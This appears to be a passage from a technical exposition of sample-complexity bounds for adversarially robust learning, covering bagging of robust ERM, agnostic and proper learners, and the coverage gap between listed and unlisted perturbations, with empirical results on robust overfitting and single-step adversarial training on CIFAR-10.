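The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality is false. It is also false for every larger q and, with q = 60d, for every larger d. For d = 10, it is false from about q = 35d onward.

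Step 4 keeps the number of perturbations k out of the bound. In the enlarged-sample count, we had to count H's labellings of all mk perturbed points, because a perturbation that fools one classifier may not fool another. Here we only need to explain the vote's mistakes, and one witness per mistake is enough, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma applies to q points instead of qk. If we had to include all perturbations of the q examples, the bound on the number of labellings would be (eqk/d)^d, and q could be of order d·log(k).

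We can't use this shortcut for a single RERM, because Step 2 needs many classifiers that err at the same witness. In the example with four inputs, whichever witness we chose for x_1, only one of the eight classifiers would err at it.

### From a left-out example to a new one

A new test example is in the same position as one that we leave out. If we draw m + 1 examples and remove one at random, the other m are an ordinary training sample. The expected robust error of the vote after training on m examples is therefore at most

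60d/(m + 1).

For d = 10, about 6,000 examples reduce the expected robust error to 10%, for any perturbation sets. The 2022 conjecture about the global one-inclusion graph also required leave-one-out bounds of this kind.

An expected value does not by itself give the PAC guarantee. Markov's inequality would give it, but would multiply the number of examples by 1/δ, which for δ = 0.01 raises 6,000 to 600,000. Both robust learning papers instead use a conversion that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy published in 2023, which replaces 1/δ with log(1/δ). *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses the same conversion for the same purpose in another learning problem.

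The conversion trains a separate vote f_t on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and tests each f_t on example t + 1. We can look at the results of these tests in two ways:

- Going forwards, example t + 1 is new to f_t. The result is therefore an unbiased estimate of the robust error of f_t.
- Going backwards, suppose we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order. Each was equally likely to come last, so the probability of a mistake is the leave-one-out average, at most 60d/(t + 1).

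Summing the second bound over all t gives at most 60d·ln(4), or about 83d, expected mistakes in the whole series of tests. The actual number could be higher by chance, but because the expected number does not grow with m, the excess is at most of order d + log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The average robust error of the votes f_t is then at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

Finally, the votes f_t vote among themselves, which at most doubles their average robust error. That completes the proof of the realizable rate.

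Montasser works out the constants of the conversion. Combining them with the 60d of Hanneke and Shaeiri gives a bound of about 50,000 examples for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The corresponding bound for a single RERM is about 6,500 examples for a million perturbations and about 12,000 for the 95 trillion versions of a 20-word sentence. With these constants, bagging has the better guarantee only for lists of more than about 10^70 perturbations. For the 8-bit images, its bound is much smaller, at 50,000 examples against 2.5 million. The constants are probably far from the best possible, but for short lists the factor log k doesn't add many examples anyway.

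### A second route through ordinary learning

Montasser's own proof removes k at a different step. For every input x, he fixes the perturbation φ(x) at which RERMs trained on random samples are most often wrong. If no perturbation attains the maximum, one that comes close is enough. φ depends on the distribution, the sample size and how RERM breaks ties, but not on the particular sample.

Replacing every x with φ(x) gives an ordinary learning problem with one point per example and VC dimension at most d. Each RERM correctly classifies every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x) for each example x, so it makes no training errors in the new problem. Standard bounds for learners that make no training errors therefore apply. The learner never has to find φ, which is used only in the proof.

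Let a be the share of RERMs that err at φ(x) for a random test example. The proof uses a recent result that the average of a² is at most of order d/m. The vote can err only if a is at least 1/2, and then a² is at least 1/4, so the probability of an error is also at most of order d/m. Using the classical 1989 bound on the average of a instead would make the error bound larger by a factor of log(m/d).

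We still have to connect RERMs trained on new samples with RERMs trained on parts of one sample. Montasser uses bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the training sample with replacement. If we draw n − 1 times from n examples, we miss any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, so enough of the RERMs are trained without it to test the vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, which they call binomial bagging, a fair coin decides whether to keep each example, so the probability of missing it is 1/2.

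### When no classifier is right everywhere

In the agnostic setting, step 5 fails because a RERM may err even on examples it trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on retained and omitted examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of H makes on the m examples. For each example i, let z_i again be the perturbation at which the largest share of the RERMs trained without i err, and let p_i be that share.

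Choose the subset A by flipping a fair coin for every example. On the retained examples, h_A makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample does, and the expected number of those is r/2. On the omitted ones, h_A errs at Σp_i/2 witnesses on average. The difference between the two counts is a sum with random signs, as in the Rademacher complexity, over m fixed points. It is therefore at most of order √(dm), whatever the size of the perturbation sets. Rearranging gives

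(1/m)·Σ p_i ≤ r/m + C·√(d/m)

for some constant C.

Each p_i is the robust loss of a mixture that draws one of the RERMs at random. The expected robust error of this mixture is therefore within order √(d/m) of the best in H, with no dependence on k. The bound of Attias and colleagues for mixtures had a factor of at least k, but it holds for all mixtures at once, while this one applies to a single mixture.

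Hanneke and Shaeiri turn the mixture into one deterministic classifier by learning a threshold u, which need not be 1/2. The classifier predicts +1 if the share of RERMs that predict +1 is at least u. Learning u avoids the problem with a majority vote, which could have twice the robust error of the mixture, as in the game algorithm.

If we draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, the classifier errs on an example with probability exactly p_i, so its average robust error over all u equals that of the mixture. At least one u must do no worse than this average, so a good u exists. Finding it takes few samples because each example reduces to one number, the lowest share in U(x) for a positive example and the highest for a negative one. The task is then to learn a threshold on a line, where d = 1.

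The full algorithm averages the shares over prefixes of the sample whose lengths run from one third to two thirds of m, and chooses u on the last third. For a best robust error of 8%, its guarantee is 8% plus ε. A refinement of the argument, which ignores small values of p_i, gives a robust error of at most

b + C·(√(b(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m),

where b is the lowest robust error in H. This is the same form as the optimal bound of Mathiasen and colleagues for ordinary learning.

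Montasser handles the agnostic setting with the reduction from 2019, but boosts bagged votes instead of the earlier realizable learner. This introduces the factor log²(m), which is about 133 for 100,000 examples with natural logarithms, so the difference between the two agnostic bounds matters.

### How many RERMs have to vote

A vote over all subsets is impossible to compute, since 1,000 examples have about 10^301 subsets. Both papers therefore sample. Montasser's algorithm repeats the following steps N times and outputs the majority vote of the N classifiers:

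1. Choose a length t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t examples of the sample.
3. Run RERM on them.

The number of calls N has to be of order d* + log(1/δ), where d* is the dual VC dimension, by the same thinning lemma as in the 2019 learner. Unlike in that learner, d* affects only the computation and not the sample size, because we already know that the full vote has a low robust error and the sampled vote only has to approximate it.

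Hanneke and Shaeiri need about d* + log(m/δ) calls for each prefix length, or roughly m times as many in total. Both numbers are much smaller than the m^d calls of 2019. The calls are also independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting must wait for the previous one.

When every input has at most k perturbations, N does not have to depend on d*. The following calculation applies standard steps to Montasser's full vote and is not a published theorem:

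1. Call an example safe if fewer than a quarter of the RERMs in the full vote err at each of its perturbations. His proof shows that all but a fraction of order (d + log(1/δ))/m of examples are safe.
2. Draw N of these RERMs at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least half of them err at one given perturbation of a safe example is at most exp(−N/8).
3. Add this up over the k perturbations. The sampled vote makes a robust error on a given safe example with probability at most k·exp(−N/8).
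4. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the safe examples on which it fails have a total probability of at most k·exp(−N/8)/δ.

The last quantity is at most ε if N is at least 8·ln(k/(εδ)). For a fixed δ, about log(k/ε) RERM calls are therefore enough. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that means 89 calls for the grid of 61 rotations and 313 for the 95 trillion sentences. So k now affects the number of calls instead of the number of examples.

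*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a sharper count for a related problem, in which a language model writes T tokens one after another and a single wrong token spoils the whole output. The T steps correspond to the k perturbations. The paper shows that log₂(2T/δ) calls suffice, regardless of ε, because the chance that a sampled vote fails at a step shrinks with the square of the share of classifiers that err there. The argument should carry over to perturbations, and replacing T with k gives 14 calls for the rotations and 55 for the sentences.

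### Fewer than d* calls can fail

In ordinary learning, bagging can work with fewer classifiers. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner (Extended Abstract)* presents Kasper Green Larsen's proof that bagging attains the optimal realizable rate in this setting. According to Montasser, the number of calls needs to grow only like log m, and later work reduced it to three. Montasser proves that nothing similar is possible for robust learning in general. For every d and every sample size m, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that any learner making at most d* − 1 RERM calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, for some class in the family and some realizable distribution. This holds however the learner combines the returned classifiers, as long as it can learn about H only through RERM.

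For example, when d = 1, we have d* = 3, so by the theorem two calls are not enough. At most one classifier in H mislabels each perturbed point in the construction, so the majority vote of any three different classifiers in H is correct on all of these points.

Now suppose the learner has only two classifiers, f and g, and consider two points:

- At the first, the correct label is +1 and f is the exception. So f predicts −1 and g predicts +1.
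- At the second, the correct label is −1 and g is the exception. So f again predicts −1 and g again predicts +1.

The two classifiers give the learner the same information about both points, but the correct labels are opposite. The input space consists of many separate blocks, each with its own random arrangement of such points, so what the learner has seen in one block does not help in another. On a new block the learner can do little better than guess, and its expected robust error is above 49%.

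For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers may be exceptions at a point. Any set of 2^(d+1) − 2 classifiers splits into two halves of 2^d − 1, so the same ambiguity arises. With 2^(d+1) − 1 classifiers, the exceptions cannot tie the vote.

The construction could still fail if RERM returned the one classifier in H with no robust errors. To prevent this, Montasser makes the class so large that many wrong classifiers also fit all m examples. For d = 1 and m = 10, his formula gives about 1.8·10^38 classifiers. The perturbation sets are of a similar size, so the result does not conflict with the bound of log(k/ε) calls when the lists are finite.

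The lower bound, which he describes as independent of the number of examples m, holds for every m but uses a class that changes with m. Once the class is fixed, more data can help. For the class just described, the union bound for finite classes guarantees a robust error below 20% with probability 99% from about 460 examples and one RERM call. The theorem therefore rules out a general method that uses fewer than d* calls and has a sample size depending only on d, ε and δ, but it does not provide a single class on which two calls fail at every sample size.

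### Keeping the output in H

When the projection number p is finite, H contains a classifier that agrees with the vote wherever less than a 1/p fraction of the RERMs disagree with the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the vote with this classifier and repeat the counting proof.

When the substitute errs at a witness z_i, at least a fraction 1/p of the RERMs trained without example i must also err there. Otherwise, the vote would be correct with less than 1/p of these RERMs disagreeing, and the substitute would have to agree with the vote. Step 2 of the proof therefore holds with 1/p in place of 1/2. The rest of the argument holds with different constants, and the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most of order p·d·log(p).

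The last stage must also change, because a vote over prefixes would again produce a classifier outside H. The learner instead picks order log(1/δ) of the prefix classifiers at random and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out examples. This gives a sample size of order (p·d·log(p) + log(1/δ))/ε for proper learners. Even without an adversary, this improves on the previous bound, from 2020, which was of order p²(d·log(p) + log(1/δ))/ε.

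For simple classes p is small. A majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, the median one, so p = 2. For intervals p is 3 if we also allow an empty interval. The intervals [0, 2], [4, 6] and [0, 6] from the example of an improper vote show that p = 2 is not enough. To see that p = 3 is, take two points that each lie in more than two thirds of the intervals. More than a third of the intervals then contain both points, and so everything in between. Every point in between therefore gets more than a third of the votes for +1, so a single interval can cover all the points where the substitute has to predict +1 without covering any where it has to predict −1. Both classes thus have proper robust learners at the classical rate, even when the perturbation sets are infinite and irregularly shaped.

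Altabaa and colleagues use a different method to obtain a predictor in the class. They label additional data with the vote and train once more on the result, which requires on the order of m·log(mT) unlabelled prompts. For finite lists, the analogous step would move the factor log k from the number of labelled inputs to the number of unlabelled inputs. It could not remove the factor, because all labels in the lower-bound construction for proper learners are +1 and a learner gains nothing from seeing them.

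### Data on which robustness still costs more

These theorems seem to contradict a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, in which the number of examples needed on Gaussian data grows with the dimension D for robust accuracy but not for ordinary accuracy. Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge this need for more examples as established in a distribution-specific setting.

A calculation with D = 10,000 shows the gap. Let every feature have mean +1 or −1 for positive inputs and the opposite mean for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner does not know the signs. It multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. The adversary may change each feature by 0.5.

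After a single training example, this classifier has an ordinary error of less than 0.01% but a robust error of nearly 100%. The robust error is still about 70% after four examples and falls to about 1% only after nine. The best linear classifier, which knows all the signs, has a robust error of practically zero, so the difficulty lies in learning a robust classifier from few examples.

This happens because small errors in the weights add up differently when an adversary alters the input. On an unaltered input, the 10,000 errors push the score in random directions and mostly cancel. The adversary pushes every feature in whichever direction hurts the classifier, so the threshold shifts by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The terms of this sum can't cancel, and after one example, noise has made it about four times as large as it should be.

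For linear classifiers with D = 10,000, the classical rate is on the order of 10,001/ε examples even in the realizable setting, far more than nine. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, √D/log(D), is about 11 before constants.

Both 2026 papers compare the number of examples robust learning needs on its hardest distribution with the number ordinary learning needs on its own hardest distribution. Ordinary learning already needs on the order of d/ε examples in the worst case, and the adversary can raise this maximum by at most a constant factor. On easier distributions, such as the Gaussian one, the adversary can still raise the number of examples needed by more than a constant factor.

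## Training on listed attacks and facing unlisted ones

The bagging theorem holds for every perturbation map, but the learner has to train with the same map that the adversary uses later. In practice an attacker may choose a perturbation that nobody listed. Let V(x) be a larger set that contains U(x), and write R_U(h) and R_V(h) for the robust error of h under each. If T is the robust training error under U, then

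R_V(h) = T + [R_U(h) − T] + [R_V(h) − R_U(h)].

The first bracket is the sampling gap, the difference between h's robust error on new examples and on the training examples under the same perturbation set. All the sample bounds so far limit this gap. The second bracket is the coverage gap, the probability that h is right on all of U(x) but wrong somewhere else in V(x). Once h is fixed, this gap doesn't depend on the training examples, and no sample bound for U limits it.

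### A classifier that is right only on the list

Suppose that all inputs are positive and the balls around them do not overlap. Let U(x) contain k points of the ball around x, and let V(x) be the whole ball. The classifier g predicts +1 at every listed point and −1 everywhere else. It makes no robust errors under U, and under V it errs on every input, so

R_U(g) = 0 and R_V(g) = 1.

Let H contain only g and the classifier that predicts +1 everywhere. Then d = 1, and both classifiers fit every sample perfectly, so RERM may return g however many examples it is given. Bagging doesn't help if RERM always picks g, because every classifier in the vote is then g.

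A learner could prefer the constant classifier here, but no such preference works for every V. One counterexample uses thresholds on a line, with a negative input at 0 and a positive input at 10, each with probability 1/2. The learner trains against shifts of −1, 0 and 1, and then faces one of two adversaries at test time. The first can shift inputs by up to 6 to the right or 1 to the left, and a threshold at 8 has robust error zero against it. The second can shift inputs by up to 6 to the left or 1 to the right, and a threshold at 3 has robust error zero against it. The point 5 must get the label −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. The training data are the same in both cases, so whichever label the learner gives this point, its robust error is at least 50% in one of them.

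If the learner knows V, it can train with V in place of U, and the bagging theorem then applies even if V is infinite. A Lipschitz bound with a large enough margin can also extend robustness from the points of a grid to the perturbations between them. Neither approach guarantees robustness to an attack that nobody anticipated.

### Robust overfitting

Experiments can separate the two gaps by using the same attack in training and testing. For image networks this is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in several small steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD with changes of up to 8 levels per colour value. The robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the 100th of 200 passes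 through the data, then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the robust training loss kept falling. Over the same period the ordinary test error fell slightly from 13.9% to 13.4%.

They also found robust overfitting on house numbers (SVHN), the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. The table gives the lowest robust test error during training and the robust test error at the end, in percent. The first two columns of numbers are for a limit on how much each colour value can change, and the last two are for a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images.

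| Dataset | Per value, lowest | Per value, end | Euclidean, lowest | Euclidean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The ImageNet results come from further training of networks that others had released, and they fluctuate much more than the rest.

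Stopping early was the most reliable remedy. Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network and used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to choose the stopping point. This gave a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the best checkpoint's 46.7%. Training to the end with penalties on the weights gave 53.0% or more, and two methods that alter the training images gave about 49%. Only additional data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier lowered the best robust error to 40.2%, as one would expect if too few examples were part of the problem.

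A simple sample bound gives a useful number for networks when the task is to choose a checkpoint. If the held-out images play no part in training, 200 checkpoints form a finite class. The union bound then guarantees, with 95% probability, that the error measured on 1,000 held-out images is within 6.7 percentage points of the true error for every checkpoint. The guarantee covers only error under the attack used, which may miss perturbations that a better search would find.

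Fitting the training data does not necessarily cause robust overfitting. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that, for well-separated data and under further conditions, large networks can have an arbitrarily small robust training error and still generalise well. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that adversarial training would find them.

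### The best results on CIFAR-10

Much larger training sets have since raised robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network with 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered images. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), this network still ranks first for CIFAR-10 on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Its accuracy may not be the best published result, since *MeanSparse* (2024) reports gains from modifying the same network after training.

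We can't tell how much of the error remaining at a test accuracy of 73.71% is a sampling gap without also knowing the robust training error under the same attack. The training data complicate the comparison further. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples, of which one in eight was a real CIFAR-10 photograph and the rest were generated images, so each of the 50,000 real photographs appeared about 1,250 times. The sample bounds assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is not true of generated images. In one of the team's fits, the lowest loss attainable with unlimited data was 0.56 for a good generator and 0.48 for a perfect one.

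From such fits, they predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. These are long extrapolations from networks with 6 to 316 million weights, but a small study of the test images suggests one reason why accuracy would level off. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network and judged 727 of them invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable enough.

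The assumption that a perturbation never changes the correct label is false for those images. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. This comparison favours the network, because nobody checked the altered images that it had classified correctly. The finding also limits how far a defender can close the coverage gap by enlarging U. At some point U includes perturbations that change the correct label, and classifying the resulting images correctly counts as a robust error.

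Training against a larger perturbation set can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of up to 8 levels classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary reference network reaches 99.44%. The robust networks are still less accurate when compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

### Training on one step and facing many

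The clearest measurements of a coverage gap come from attempts to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. The fast gradient sign method replaces the search for a perturbation with one step, which moves every colour value by a fixed amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks this way and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. In both training and testing, each colour value could change by at most 8 levels.

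In the next table, the third column is the share of colour values whose change ends up strictly between zero and the limit. This share follows from the training rule if we ignore the clipping of very dark and very bright values. The last two columns are accuracies in percent.

| Start of the step | Step in levels | Intermediate changes | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | None | 85.18 | 0.00 |
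| Random | 8 | 50% | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10 | 37.5% | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16 | None | 86.05 | 0.00 |

A step of 8 levels from the original image changes every value by exactly the limit. A step of 16 from a random start does the same, because the cut-off brings every value back to the limit. In both cases the network never trains on smaller changes, and PGD fools it on every image. Successful attacks on it tend to use changes between zero and the limit, so it resembles the classifier g, which is right at the listed points and wrong between them.

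Wong and colleagues offer this lack of variety as one possible reason for the failure, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In their experiments, training also failed at steps above 11 levels, even though a quarter of the values still get intermediate changes with a random start and a step of 12.

Training against a single-step attack can lead to catastrophic overfitting, which sets in within a few passes through the data. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that accuracy under the single-step attack rises rapidly while accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. The drop also occurs on the training images, so a shortage of examples cannot be the cause. Running a stronger attack on a small batch of training data can detect this failure. Rice and colleagues point out that this test does not detect robust overfitting, which appears only on new images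 and under the same attack as in training.

With a suitable random start, however, a search that takes little compute can protect a network against perturbations that were absent from its training. Wong and colleagues confirmed this for small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by computing the exact robust accuracy over the whole perturbation set. For pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained with single steps correctly classified 96.8% of the digits, and the one trained with PGD 96.7%. The PGD attack had given estimates of 97.53% and 97.66%, so it missed errors on at most about 1% of the digits. Both networks had been trained for changes of up to 0.3, but the exact computation took too long at that size.

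The problem returns when the limit is large. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a newer single-step method, N-FGSM, with 10-step training on CIFAR-100. For changes of up to 8 levels, N-FGSM had 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack and 10-step training had 23.78%. For changes of up to 32 levels, the accuracies fell to 0.00% and 4.13%. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain single-step training as a baseline prone to this failure.

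### Other kinds of perturbation

For CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used two limits on the attacker, one of 8 levels per colour value and one of 128 levels on the Euclidean distance. The perturbation sets these limits define overlap, but neither contains the other. An attacker under the Euclidean limit may change a single value by 128 levels, while one under the per-value limit may change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, a Euclidean distance of about 443.

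For linear classifiers, we can calculate when protection against one attacker carries over to the other. If a classifier gives equal weight w to n features and ignores the rest, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can shift its threshold by 8nw, and the Euclidean attacker can shift it by 128w√n. The first shift is at least as large when n is 256 or more, so protection against changes of 8 levels then also covers the Euclidean attacker. When n is 16, the Euclidean attacker can shift the threshold four times as far, and more training data would not remove this difference.

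Testing a network under only one limit can therefore miss failures under another. This is one of the main claims of *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing framework. Its tests attack ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under three distance measures.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that rotating and shifting images is enough to fool image networks. A limit on the change in each colour value excludes most of these attacks. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by 255 levels, far above a limit of 8. A defender can list rotations and shifts instead. Listing every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts gives k = 775, and the enlarged-sample count then limits the VC dimension of the robust loss class to about 22·d. This bound controls the sampling gap for RERM on the list, but angles between the listed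 ones are still part of the coverage gap.

For language models, a list of known jailbreak prompts could serve as U. Low error on new requests combined with those prompts guarantees nothing about a differently worded attack, however large the training sample. Bartoldson and colleagues see the difficulty of robust classification on CIFAR-10 as a warning that making large models robust may be impractical or even impossible. They argue by analogy, since their experiments cover only small photographs.

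Past defences give a more direct reason for caution. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that stronger or adaptive attacks later broke many heuristic defences. Rice and colleagues list examples, including methods that try to detect altered images and methods that preprocess them. These defences had performed well against the attacks their designers tried.

### What the bounds explain about networks

For large networks, the VC dimension d is usually at least of the order of the number of weights. One of the more efficient networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 79 million weights. If its VC dimension is also 79 million, the classical lower bound (d − 1)/(32ε) requires about 25 million examples at ε = 0.1, and the agnostic rate d/ε² is 7.9 billion, ignoring constant factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, yet the network reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the help of generated images.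 The lower bound is for the hardest distribution, and photographs are evidently easier.

A bound that depends only on d also cannot explain why longer training hurts. A network's best and last checkpoints belong to the same class H, so they have the same bound, but their robust test errors on CIFAR-10 differed by 8.2 percentage points. A larger class does not necessarily lead to higher robust test error either. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, sufficiently wide networks had lower robust test errors, although robust overfitting occurred at every width.

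Another difficulty is that adversarial training only approximates RERM. The realizable bagging proof requires every classifier to be correct on all perturbations of the examples it was trained on. A network with catastrophic overfitting doesn't meet this condition, because it misclassifies some perturbations of its own training examples.

The agnostic proof allows for imperfect training. Suppose each classifier's robust training error is at most τ above the best possible on the examples it keeps. Then the argument of Hanneke and Shaeiri still works, with τ added to their bound on the mixture's robust error. This extension is a short calculation, not a theorem from their paper. But τ must include errors on perturbations the training attack missed, so a low training error under a weak attack doesn't mean τ is small.

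### Would a vote of networks help?

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging adversarially trained networks could improve robust accuracy on new images or reduce robust overfitting, but leave the question open. They also suggest that a vote may add capacity, much as a larger network does. The results for wider networks are consistent with this idea but don't establish a formal equivalence.

Computation would limit how closely an experiment could follow the theory. For changes of up to 8 levels per color value in a CIFAR-10 image, the formula log₂(2k/δ) from the related work on language models gives about 12,600 networks at δ = 0.01. Training them would take about 55 days on one GPU with the fast method of Wong and colleagues, which reaches 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes per network. A vote among far fewer networks might work in practice, but the theory would not guarantee it. In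 binomial bagging, each network trains on only about half of the images, which could lower accuracy by more than the vote raises it.

The comparison would have to include a single network trained with early stopping, since early stopping alone removes most of the loss from robust overfitting. The attack would also have to target the vote as a whole, because testing with perturbations that each fool a single member would make the vote look more robust than it is.
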